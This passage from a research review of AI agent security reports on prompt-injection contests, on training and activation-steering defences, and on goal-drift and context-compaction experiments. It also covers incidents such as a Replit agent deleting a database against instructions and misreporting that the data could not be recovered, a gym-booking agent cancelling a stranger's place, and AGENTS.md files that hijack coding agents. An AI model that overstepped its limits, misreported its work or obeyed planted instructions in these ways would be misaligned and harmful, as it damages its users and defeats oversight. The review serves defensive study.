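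An attack's chance of success also depends on what the attacker knows. Dziemian and colleagues showed contestants the whole conversation up to the point of attack and told them exactly which action to cause. Someone emailing a false invoice to a firm has to guess most of that. The researchers therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Attackers who can see the agent's reply and continue over several turns could succeed more often, but the study did not test them.

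### What a hundred attempts add up to

A firm deciding whether to trust an agent needs to convert the success rate per attempt into the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. By the earlier formula, 100 independent attempts with a 1% success rate give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. On the same assumption, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% per attempt, and 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

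In the contest, Opus faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 in each. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, as the formula assumes, contestants should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, or 30 of them, but they broke 13. Part of the gap may arise because contestants did not spread their effort evenly. The gap also suggests that there were two kinds of scenario, some that skilled people could break repeatedly and others that held against everything they tried. A firm is in more danger than the formula implies if its agent is of the first kind, and much safer if its agent is of the second.

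Attackers also learn from each other and from their own successes. One template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when contestants found reusable templates. Attempts made after such a discovery are far more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

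A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once might succeed if the attacker sends the same text again. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

### More attacks, weaker defence

Developers run an automated attacker against a model, keep every attack that works and train the model to resist those attacks. The PIPETTE study tested whether a better attacker produces a better defence, and found that it produced a worse one in three of four comparisons.

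He and colleagues used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections. They ran each tool on 560 practice tasks against two small models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Against Qwen, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and yielded 4,282. Against Llama, PISmith broke 27.32% of the tasks and RL-Hammer broke 25.18%.

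The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learns to take the same actions on a poisoned document that it took on the clean version. In reinforcement learning, it chooses its own actions and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task without doing the attacker's. Finally, they attacked the trained models with three methods not used in training, one fixed and two search-based, and recorded the highest of the three success rates. The last column of the table gives the results when they used their own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red.

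| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

The final test had only 40 tasks, so a difference of one or two is weak evidence. PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three rows, but in two of those the difference was that small, and in the remaining row it produced the stronger defence by one task. The largest difference is in the first row, where attacks succeeded on 19 tasks with PISmith's collection and 11 with the other. These results show that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they aren't enough to show that bigger collections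 usually make a defence worse.

The 40 tasks were also atypical. The researchers chose tasks on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B, because each search takes around 250 runs of the agent and they did not want to waste runs on hopeless targets. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate for AgentDojo as a whole.

He and colleagues think the attack tools kept reusing the same tricks. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, reusing it on every task earns as much reward as finding a new one. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but those features respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist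 that trick and little else.

To test the explanation, the researchers needed a measure of how many different tricks a collection contains. They had a language model write a short account of how each attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers, and turned each account into a vector **x**, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then built a "dictionary" **D** of 32 basic strategies, also as vectors, and looked for a small set of weights **γ** that rebuilds a new attack from them, by minimising

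½‖**x** − **Dγ**‖² + λ‖**γ**‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor match, and the second penalises the use of many strategies. Another language model then graded how fully the chosen strategies explain the attack, and the researchers converted the grade to a scale from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that the attack is a rewording of existing strategies.

They used this score to measure how well each tool's collection explained a set of attacks that neither tool had produced. RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE-Red gives the attacking model an extra reward of 1 minus the score whenever an attack succeeds, so a working attack with an unfamiliar strategy earns the most. Its collections reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama, and they produced the best defence in all four rows of the table.

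This fits the explanation but does not prove it. PIPETTE-Red also broke more practice tasks than either of the other tools and collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, so its advantage could come partly from quantity. A cleaner experiment would compare attack collections of equal size that differ only in variety. He and colleagues acknowledge that the tools differ in other ways, that nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and that they have not shown that narrow coverage is the only cause.

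### Keeping the agent useful

Imitation training gave lower hijacking rates than reinforcement learning in every row. But after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama agent completed only 15% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 40%. This partly explains its lower hijacking rate, since an agent that fails at most tasks will also fail at some of the attacker's.

The second half of PIPETTE tries to avoid this. It trains the agent to make two checks in its reasoning before each action: whether the latest data contains an instruction, and whether every planned tool call serves a goal that the user set. The training also gives credit word by word. For each token *y* that the agent produces after reading a poisoned document, the software calculates

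log [*P*(*y* | told to ignore the injection) / *P*(*y* | told to obey it)].

A positive value means the token is more typical of an agent resisting the attack, so training makes that token more likely. With a single reward for the whole task, an agent that ignored the attack but failed to finish gets the same zero as one that paid the attacker, and the reward doesn't show where the agent went wrong.

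After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%, and Llama stayed at about 41%. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both models. On the 40 chosen tasks, the success rate of the stronger of the two search programs fell from 70% to 5% against Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% against gpt-oss-20b. Its success rate was 30% against SecOPD, the earlier trained version of Qwen3.6-27B.

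Those are large improvements, though the searches were far from the strongest possible. They learned from the agent's behaviour, but the attacking model was small and the researchers gave them no instructions aimed at PIPETTE's method. Nasr and colleagues mainly argue that a defence should be tested against an attacker who has studied it. When they did this with Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIPETTE's 10% should be considered provisional until someone seriously tries to break it.

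The number of successful attacks that a vendor's testers found doesn't show how many distinct techniques the testing covered, how the agent held up against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, or how often the hardened agent still finished its job. Drawing on the study, Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* sensibly suggests that firms buying an agent ask the vendor about all three.

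### Steering the model while it reads

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) alters a model's activations while it reads, without changing the model permanently as training does. The idea is that text the model is about to obey produces different activations from text it treats as information, and that software can remove the difference.

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, ran pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the model followed a planted instruction. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction *d*, which roughly stands for "treat this as an instruction". He kept a direction only if subtracting it made the model obey less and, where he could test this, adding it made the model obey more. Most candidates failed one check or another. In use, the software changes the activations *h* of every token in a tool result to

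*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ · (*h* − *ασd*) / ‖*h* − *ασd*‖,

where *σ* sets the scale and *α* the strength. The subtraction pushes the text away from "instruction", and the rest of the formula restores the activations to their original size. The software edits all tool output in the same way, so it never has to decide which sentence is an attack, and an attacker has no such decision to fool.

On 180 AgentDojo cases, the defence cut the hijacking rate from 47.5% to 7.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 23.9% to 0.6% for Gemma-4-31B. Across the five models Russinovich tested, the agents kept 93% to 100% of their ordinary performance. An attacking program that rewrote its text over six rounds succeeded 67% of the time against gpt-oss-20b without the defence and 17.5% of the time with it. Russinovich also gave an attacker the defence's exact direction and strength, the most helpful information an attacker could have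 about it, and the attacker succeeded in 2 of 52 cases.

The defence works less well when the attacker doesn't need a new action. In what Russinovich calls parameter manipulation, the agent makes a tool call that the user wanted but fills in a value that the attacker chose. A search over different wordings achieved this in 13 of 18 cases, compared with 3 of 18 for attacks that tried to trigger a different tool. The most effective wordings were bland corrections that didn't sound like commands. In the banking tasks, a false line on a bill worked best.

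This is the weak point of the accounts agent, which has to take account numbers from invoices even if it never follows instructions in them. Russinovich found that the model's decision to accept a false value could be detected only as it wrote that value, not while it read the document, which would explain why steering the document's text does so little. SecAlign, an older training method related to Meta-SecAlign, held the same search to 1 of 18, although its training had included the same families of wording. CounterSteer also needs access to the model's internals, so a firm can use it on an open-weight model it runs itself but would have to rely on the developer to add it to a closed model.

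### From a success rate to a loss

Every experiment here starts with an attack already in front of the agent. In ordinary use, most documents contain no attack, and the number that do depends on how many people are attempting one, which can't be measured in a laboratory. Suppose the accounts agent reads 2,000 invoices a month and each planted instruction has an independent 0.5% chance of working. With no planted instructions, the risk of hijacking is zero. With 20 a month, the chance of at least one success is about 10%, and with 500 it is about 92%. The success rate per planted instruction is the same in all three cases, so the firm would need evidence from real incidents and deployed systems to know which case it is in.

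The experiments measure harm even less well. AgentDojo records a success when money leaves a simulated account, but it doesn't simulate a bank calling the finance manager to query the payment or reversing it the next day. The scores also don't account for how serious each success is. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, marking an email as read counts the same as hiding a back door in a company's software.

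## Experiments on gradual drift from the assigned task

Drift is harder to score than hijacking, where the agent either pays the attacker or doesn't. Researchers have to write down what the agent should do, let it work for many steps, and measure how far its actions move away from that. Three studies have done this most directly, one from May 2025 and two from March 2026. The same six people wrote both later studies and built them on the first, so the three are not fully independent.

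### A fund manager with two possible goals

Arike and colleagues made the agent a portfolio manager at a fictional investment firm. Its system prompt set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited only one of the goals. Each step in the simulation was one quarter, in which the agent read its messages, checked prices, and bought or sold stocks. For 30 quarters, emails and news articles favoured the other goal. Once the agent started to drift, further articles praised its new strategy.

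The researchers ran four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) 20 times each, with and without this pressure. If *φ*₀ is the share of its available money that an agent invests in line with its assigned goal without pressure, and *φ*₁ is the share with pressure, then

drift = max(0, *φ*₀ − *φ*₁).

An agent that invests 80% of its money correctly when left alone and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2.

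When the system prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the drift under the first prompt may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of vague instructions, since a human fund manager might also change course after dozens of investor complaints.

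In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit first so that it could cut emissions later. It then had to notice when the fund reached its target size and switch back. Longer profit phases led to more drift, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it occasionally kept stocks it should have sold. Some of those runs had profit phases of 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens.

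Across the models, agents failed to sell old holdings more often than they bought the wrong new ones. This kind of drift is easy to overlook in a log of actions because a missed sale leaves no entry.

### Newer models with an older model's record

Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored the state of the portfolio in each quarter *t*:

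drift(*t*) = ½ − ½ × (*S* − *M*) / *T*,

where *S* is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, *M* is the money in the other stocks, and *T* is the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. Unlike the first study's cumulative score, it can return to 0 if the agent corrects itself.

With a strengthened prompt to maximise profit, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift for all 30 quarters. The researchers then gave each newer model the record of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let the model continue from there for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both steady on their own, generally drifted further. Versions that reason before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the temporary goal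 lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did so.

A firm could create this situation by switching models in the middle of a job, or by having one agent hand its work to another. But in the experiments, the new model inherited the old portfolio as well as the old record. In the 32-quarter version, most models invested new money correctly but left the old stocks unsold. Their instructions were to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, so leaving the old stocks unsold fairly counts as drift, though it is a milder failure than copying the earlier agent's purchases. In the pressure test, all ten takeover runs for each model also started from the same GPT-4o mini record.

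The effect was weaker in a second simulation, where the agent ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. Its instructions were to put insured patients first, but messages and patient deaths pushed it to put the sickest first. The drift score was the share of possible ordering errors that the agent made. Of the models that took over GPT-4o mini's record from the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B showed much remaining drift. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio, but did not test this.

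### Coding agents told to put speed before security

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, 2026) studied goal drift in software development. They used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. In each run, the agent handled 12 programming requests in random order and had a rule to follow in its system prompt.

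The rules set one value against another. In one experiment, the agent had to make a payment service faster by using stored login information instead of checking the user's token again before each sensitive operation, while comments in the code argued for checking it again. In another, the rule required the check and the comments argued against it. Two other pairs of experiments set convenience against security and the usefulness of data against privacy. The researchers ran each experiment ten times per model, with and without the comments, and a program searched the agent's code for text that showed whether the agent had followed the rule.

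GPT-5 mini drifted most. When its rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, it broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. Another model checked for deliberate violations and found that these rose from 0% to 100% over the same period. When its rule required it to export users' records without anonymising them, GPT-5 mini followed the rule if there were no comments but almost always broke it if there were. Haiku also drifted towards privacy and security in two of the three pairs. Both models rarely broke rules that already favoured those values. Grok was the exception, sometimes breaking its rule by exporting personal data after seeing comments that anonymising made the data less accurate.

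Many developers would approve of most of these violations, since one of the rules told the agent to write passwords directly into the code. Similarly, the agent counted as drifting in the hospital simulation treats the sickest patient first. A drift score measures how far an agent departs from an instruction, not whether the instruction was good. But an agent that drops its rules whenever someone cites a good cause is still a problem for a firm, because an attacker can cite one too.

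### Where the pressure resembles prompt injection

The coding experiment is close to a test of prompt injection. The agent reads the comments in files as it works, and the strongest comments are orders, such as a notice that bans exporting raw user data with immediate effect. If an attacker had written them, this would be indirect prompt injection, and an agent that obeyed them would have been hijacked. Violations rose over the 12 requests, but this doesn't rule out injection as the explanation, because the agent had also read more comments by the ninth request than by the first. The researchers warn that someone with access to the code could use such comments to manipulate an agent.

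The original emails and articles in the investment simulation arrive in the user's turn and only argue for the other goal, so they are more like lobbying than injection. Menon and colleagues also tested a direct conflict, in which a user message told the agent to pursue the opposite of its system prompt's goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, although they had kept to their assigned goal through 30 quarters of emails. Qwen3-235B was better than Gemini at following the system prompt in this test but drifted badly when it continued from GPT-4o mini's record. Training a model to rank its instructions, one of the main defences against injection, may therefore do little to prevent drift.

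### Imitation, temporary goals and conflicting values

Arike and colleagues proposed that agents drift because they imitate their own earlier actions. Another possible explanation is that the system prompt is too far back in the context. To test this, they replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most drift scores fell well below their original level, so distance alone explained little of the drift.

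The researchers then replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and most in the models that had drifted most before. However, an agent that copies random text cannot trade, and the score counts this as maximum drift. The test shows that models copy the form of earlier replies, but it is poor evidence that they copy earlier goals. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence "suggestive".

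The takeover experiment is better evidence for imitation, because the same model with the same prompt behaved differently when it was given another agent's record. Models can also be influenced by their own earlier actions. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

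A second proposed mechanism is that an agent comes to treat a temporary goal as its main one. This fits GPT-4o mini's behaviour in the first study. When researchers asked about its goal at the end of a run that combined a temporary goal with pressure, it usually named one other than its original. The mechanism fits newer models less well, because they generally recognised that the main goal had resumed, even when they failed to sell the old stocks. The evidence for it is therefore weak and mostly concerns a model that few firms would now choose.

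Conflict between an instruction and a model's trained values has more support as an explanation for drift, because Saebo and colleagues tested each conflict in both directions and found very different results. But they could not guarantee that the comments on both sides were equally persuasive. In the first study, agents drifted more from profit towards lower emissions than the other way round, which could likewise reflect either the models' values or the wording of the emails.

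### Instructions lost in a summary

An agent can also depart from its instructions because they are no longer in its context. On a long job, the record of the work eventually becomes too large for the model. The agent's software then has a model summarise the record, discards the original and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents do this, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

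In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after their context is compacted. An agent received a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, worked for a while, and then received a request that would break the rule. With the full record in context, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of runs. Agents that were never given a rule took the same actions in 47% of runs, so many of the agents that broke a rule after compaction were acting as they would have without one.

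Chen also isolated the cause in one model, GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when it had a long, unsummarised record, broke it 60% of the time when a summary left the rule out, and never broke it when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is the most direct causal test of any mechanism here. The overall violation rate depends heavily on summary length, rising from 7% to 28% as Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15.

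In Chen's tests, compaction could lose rules from user messages, stored memories and tool results, but rules in the system prompt were safe because the software kept that prompt intact. Compaction might therefore preserve the accounts agent's referral rules but lose the finance manager's message on Tuesday saying "don't pay Harris & Co. until I've spoken to them".

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested a similar case, modelled on a reported incident. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to take no action until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the instruction survived. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction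 reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. The remaining deletions suggest that the summary had also distorted the task in other ways. In one example, it had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

Across the wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of the instructions the researchers had inserted. These tests probably overstate the loss in ordinary work, because the researchers built the chat records by joining about 128 unrelated conversations, and a summariser could reasonably drop an instruction from the first one.

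*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger agents on jobs lasting hours. One job was to rebuild a program under three rules, which banned copying the original, using the internet and wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first compaction summary omitted about one of these rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the software's instructions were to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. But the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, so the lost rules cannot explain why they started.

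The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary lost 6% of the instructions on what to build, but roughly 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often infer what it is building from its files, but not which folder the user told it not to touch.

An instruction may also lose influence while it is still in the context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models formatting rules at the start of a simulated debugging session. With the number of extra tool descriptions held constant across conversation lengths, Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It always followed a rule to include an incident number.

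Gamage attributes this to the model paying less attention to the rules as text accumulates. The experiments did not measure attention directly, and Gemma 4 31B was almost unaffected. Imitation could explain part of the difference, since the model can copy the incident number format from every earlier reply but has nothing similar to copy when following a ban. If bans on payments behave like bans on bullet points, which Gamage did not test, an agent could keep filling in every required field on a payment form while making payments it was told not to make.

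### Drift when nobody applies pressure

Gamage's agents encountered no arguments against their rules, nor did most agents in the compaction tests. Other 2026 studies tested for drift in ordinary tasks, with mixed results.

The most reassuring result comes from *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which tests coding agents as they build browser games over very long runs. None of the agents drifted from the goal. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's work still served the goal 100% of the time in the last quarter of the run, while its adherence to its original plan fell to 91.4%. Nearly all the unplanned work was useful, and much of it had been approved after the agent wrote the plan. Another model, Kimi K3, served the goal 96.1% of the time, or 99.3% if violations of process rules are not counted. By this report's definition, though, an agent that gradually starts breaking such rules has drifted, even if the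 game turns out well.

Chat assistants seem to stay on task less reliably. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports drift in 160 of 449 sessions with assistants for older adults. In five of the six types of session, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle. These assistants only held conversations, so the result may not apply to agents that act through tools.

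In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a small Hong Kong investment firm whose agent emailed quarterly updates to clients. Only professional investors who had agreed to marketing were eligible. In ten runs without pressure, the agent kept to those limits. Voroshilov then added six messages from a manager who wanted more recipients, one of which read "I need a serious number by end of day." None of them told the agent to relax a limit.

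The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its system prompt stated the limits, and in 13 of 15 when the prompt was a vague one about helping with client communications. In one run with the vague prompt, it emailed 220 people when only 14 were eligible. In every pressured run, the agent searched at least once for contacts outside the limits, so counting only emails would have missed most of the early signs of drift. The experiment covered one simulated firm and mainly one model, but a manager asking for bigger numbers is much more typical of office life than a stream of hostile news articles.

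Coding agents also exceed their instructions on harmless tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that Claude Code never did so when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1% of matched tasks when they removed that statement. *SNARE* (2026) reports such behaviour in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, although its software was designed to favour scenarios likely to cause it. Neither figure measures gradual drift, because an agent can exceed its instructions as soon as it starts, for example by deleting the wrong file.

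### Writing down the task first

Every drift experiment needs a way to tell when the agent has left its task. Voroshilov's vague prompt set no written limit, so the study could score the agent's emails only because the researcher knew which clients the law allowed the firm to contact. The investment and coding studies avoided this problem by giving agents two opposing options and naming one as correct, but real jobs are seldom so clearly defined. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is no standard criterion for goal drift, and that it is still hard to distinguish an agent that changes priorities because of new information from one that has misunderstood its orders.

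A firm that wants to measure drift therefore has to record the task, its limits and any later changes that someone approves. The accounts agent's referral rules could be checked because the firm had written them down before the backlog began. Comparing an agent only with its first plan would count every approved change as drift, while comparing it only with its latest summary would miss any rule left out of that summary. Even with a good record, a firm can't learn much from the published drift rates about how often its own agent will drift. In most tests, the three main studies ran each model ten or twenty times. They also used simulated workplaces and put the agents under stronger or more persistent pressure than most would face.

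## Incidents, disclosed flaws and scans of deployed agents

Simulated workplaces can't show how often agents go wrong in real ones. Reports from deployed systems could, but they differ widely in strength. The strongest describe a loss that the affected person or company has confirmed. Others describe an attack that someone detected in use, often on an unnamed customer's computer. Researchers who demonstrate a flaw show that an attack would work, not that anyone has tried it. Counts of suspicious files and tools are the weakest evidence of harm, because nobody knows whether an agent ever acted on them.

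### Deleted data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit that had access to the application's live database. He told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the database and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin published the exchange, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. No one had attacked the agent, and it used only the access that Replit's product had given it.

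This is strong evidence because the customer and the vendor agree on the main facts, which the vendor had good reason to dispute. It also shows that an agent can be wrong about the effects of its own actions, so a report that relies on what an agent wrote afterwards needs other evidence.

A similar case is less well sourced. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* mentions in passing an assistant that kept deleting a Meta executive's inbox after the executive told it to stop. Agents behaved similarly in Wang and colleagues' compaction tests.

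The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, does not belong with these cases, because OpenAI's agents broke in instead of using access that anyone had given them. No named victim has confirmed a loss from any of the prompt injections described below.

### The agent that booked a gym class

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who runs an AI company in Melbourne, asked an agent to book him into a popular pilates class. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, the agent booked him into classes months in advance, which the gym's rules did not allow. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and told Bird he had moved from fourth place to third.

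The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the agent's explanation of how it did this. The agent sent requests to the booking system's API, the interface that other programs use. The API refused when the agent tried to make a booking or join a waiting list for another customer, but it did not check who was cancelling a place. The agent could therefore remove the stranger but could not put them back when Bird asked it to.

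The agent appears to have used Bird's own login, so no one stole a credential. The server permitted the cancellation, but only because a developer had left out a check. The case therefore falls somewhere between misusing access and breaking in.

Accounts differ on what Bird had asked for when the agent acted. In the BBC's version, he wondered whether the agent could move him up the list, and it replied that it had done so. In The Next Web's version, the agent had already cancelled the other customer's place while testing what it could do. The order affects how far the agent exceeded its instructions. Florian Roth, a security researcher whom The Next Web cites, argues that Bird in effect asked for a hack, because the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue. This argument fails if the agent acted before Bird asked.

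The story spread widely, but nearly all of it comes from one man and his agent. The Australian broadcaster ABC published it on 10 August 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued a notice the next day, but it only restates the ABC's report and then gives advice. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary and does not independently confirm the story. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* notes that no Australian regulator or police force has publicly called it an attack.

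The company behind the booking software told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and nobody has identified the customer who lost the place. Bird has deleted his original blog post and declined to speak to the BBC. The flaw is ordinary and his account is plausible, but the main evidence that the agent removed anyone is the agent's own message.

Even if every detail is accurate, the case is poor evidence of gradual drift, because the agent went from booking classes to removing a stranger within one evening. ASD classifies it as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user wanted.

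### Passwords read in ten sessions

NordLayer, a security company, says its monitoring product AI Scout found a slower case at an unnamed customer. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that a quality assurance engineer had asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token it needed. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

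The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks. Each time, the file's contents, including the passwords, entered the model's context and so left the customer's network for the AI provider that ran the model. The passwords were "exposed" in this sense, and TechRadar does not report that anyone misused them.

Most of this happened because the assistant did as it was told. The project's authors had put the token in the same file as everything else and directed the assistant to it. The assistant departed further from the task when it opened a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file and, without stopping to ask, retrieved all the computer's environment variables. These are settings that programs can read, and they often include passwords. The assistant then wrote that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

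The case is better evidence about supervision than about drift, because the assistant repeated a harmful action for three weeks using access that its owner had given it. It behaved the same way in ten sessions, whereas drift would have meant starting by reading only the token and gradually taking more.

NordLayer's second example had even more human involvement. A company had connected its assistant to Confluence, a system for internal documents, but the connection seemed to block certain pages. An employee asked whether a new API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer says that agents don't know a company's rules because nobody has trained them as employees, and that they don't retain rules between sessions, but in this case the employee suggested the workaround.

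### Attacks caught on customers' machines

On 23 April 2026, Field Effect, a company that monitors its customers' computers for attacks, detected data-stealing software on a Mac. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Code, had downloaded a file from an untrusted site, made it executable and run it. The software showed the user a fake system message asking for the computer's password. Within two minutes of the first download, it had collected saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data and uploaded them to a remote server. It then installed another program to keep the attacker's access.

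Field Effect believes that the attacker deceived the human operator, who then prompted the agent to run the commands. Others had already linked the download site to fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code. If Field Effect is right, the case isn't indirect prompt injection, because the instruction came from the person entitled to give it. A model trained to rank instructions by their source could have followed that ranking correctly and still run the malware.

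The agent worked with the operator's own access to the machine, and Field Effect found its actions hard to distinguish from normal ones. Coding agents often download scripts and open many files in quick succession. This one also continued with harmless work during the attack, so ordinary commands were mixed with malicious ones. Because data left a real computer, this is stronger evidence of harm than any laboratory test, but the only public account comes from the company that sold the monitoring.

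Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a case closer to pure injection. Forever's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a package from the public JavaScript library npm that was already known to be malicious. Forever traced the instruction to a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder.

Coding agents read developers' instructions from AGENTS.md files when they start work in a folder. A working attack file of this kind, planted on a customer's computer, targeted OpenAI's Codex. It looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and relied on the user's own access to the computer. Forever blocked the installation, so the customer suffered no reported loss.

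Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever suggests that a website saved it, since a web page can put a file in the Downloads folder without a click and choose its name. The researchers built a page that did this, so the route is possible. The user could also have saved the file by hand or unpacked it from an archive.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex obeyed the file in more than 90% of attempts in Forever's tests. In most attempts, the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opened a calculator. They ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex refused a short request to install a package, so the file's length and dull tone helped the attack. The file also made Codex change computer-wide settings, so the attacker's command would run in every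 later session, in any project.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own file, which told the agent to send its requests through a server they controlled and described the server as a company's internal gateway. The agent complied about half the time. Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers copied and used to take over the account, so manipulating a valid agent led to ordinary credential theft. The 90% and 50% figures can't be used to compare the two products because the files asked for different things.

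Forever's post gives two versions of how many of its customers are exposed. According to its executive summary, about half of customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder. According to an introduction for managers, half of the companies measured have employees who use such assistants at all. Both can be true only if nearly every company with these assistants runs one in Downloads. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that Forever sells monitoring for agents and that nobody has independently checked its numbers. The figures measure how many companies could be attacked, and the post describes only one planted file.

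### How EchoLeak took data out of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and documents. In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of an AI security company, disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider extract this information by sending one email.

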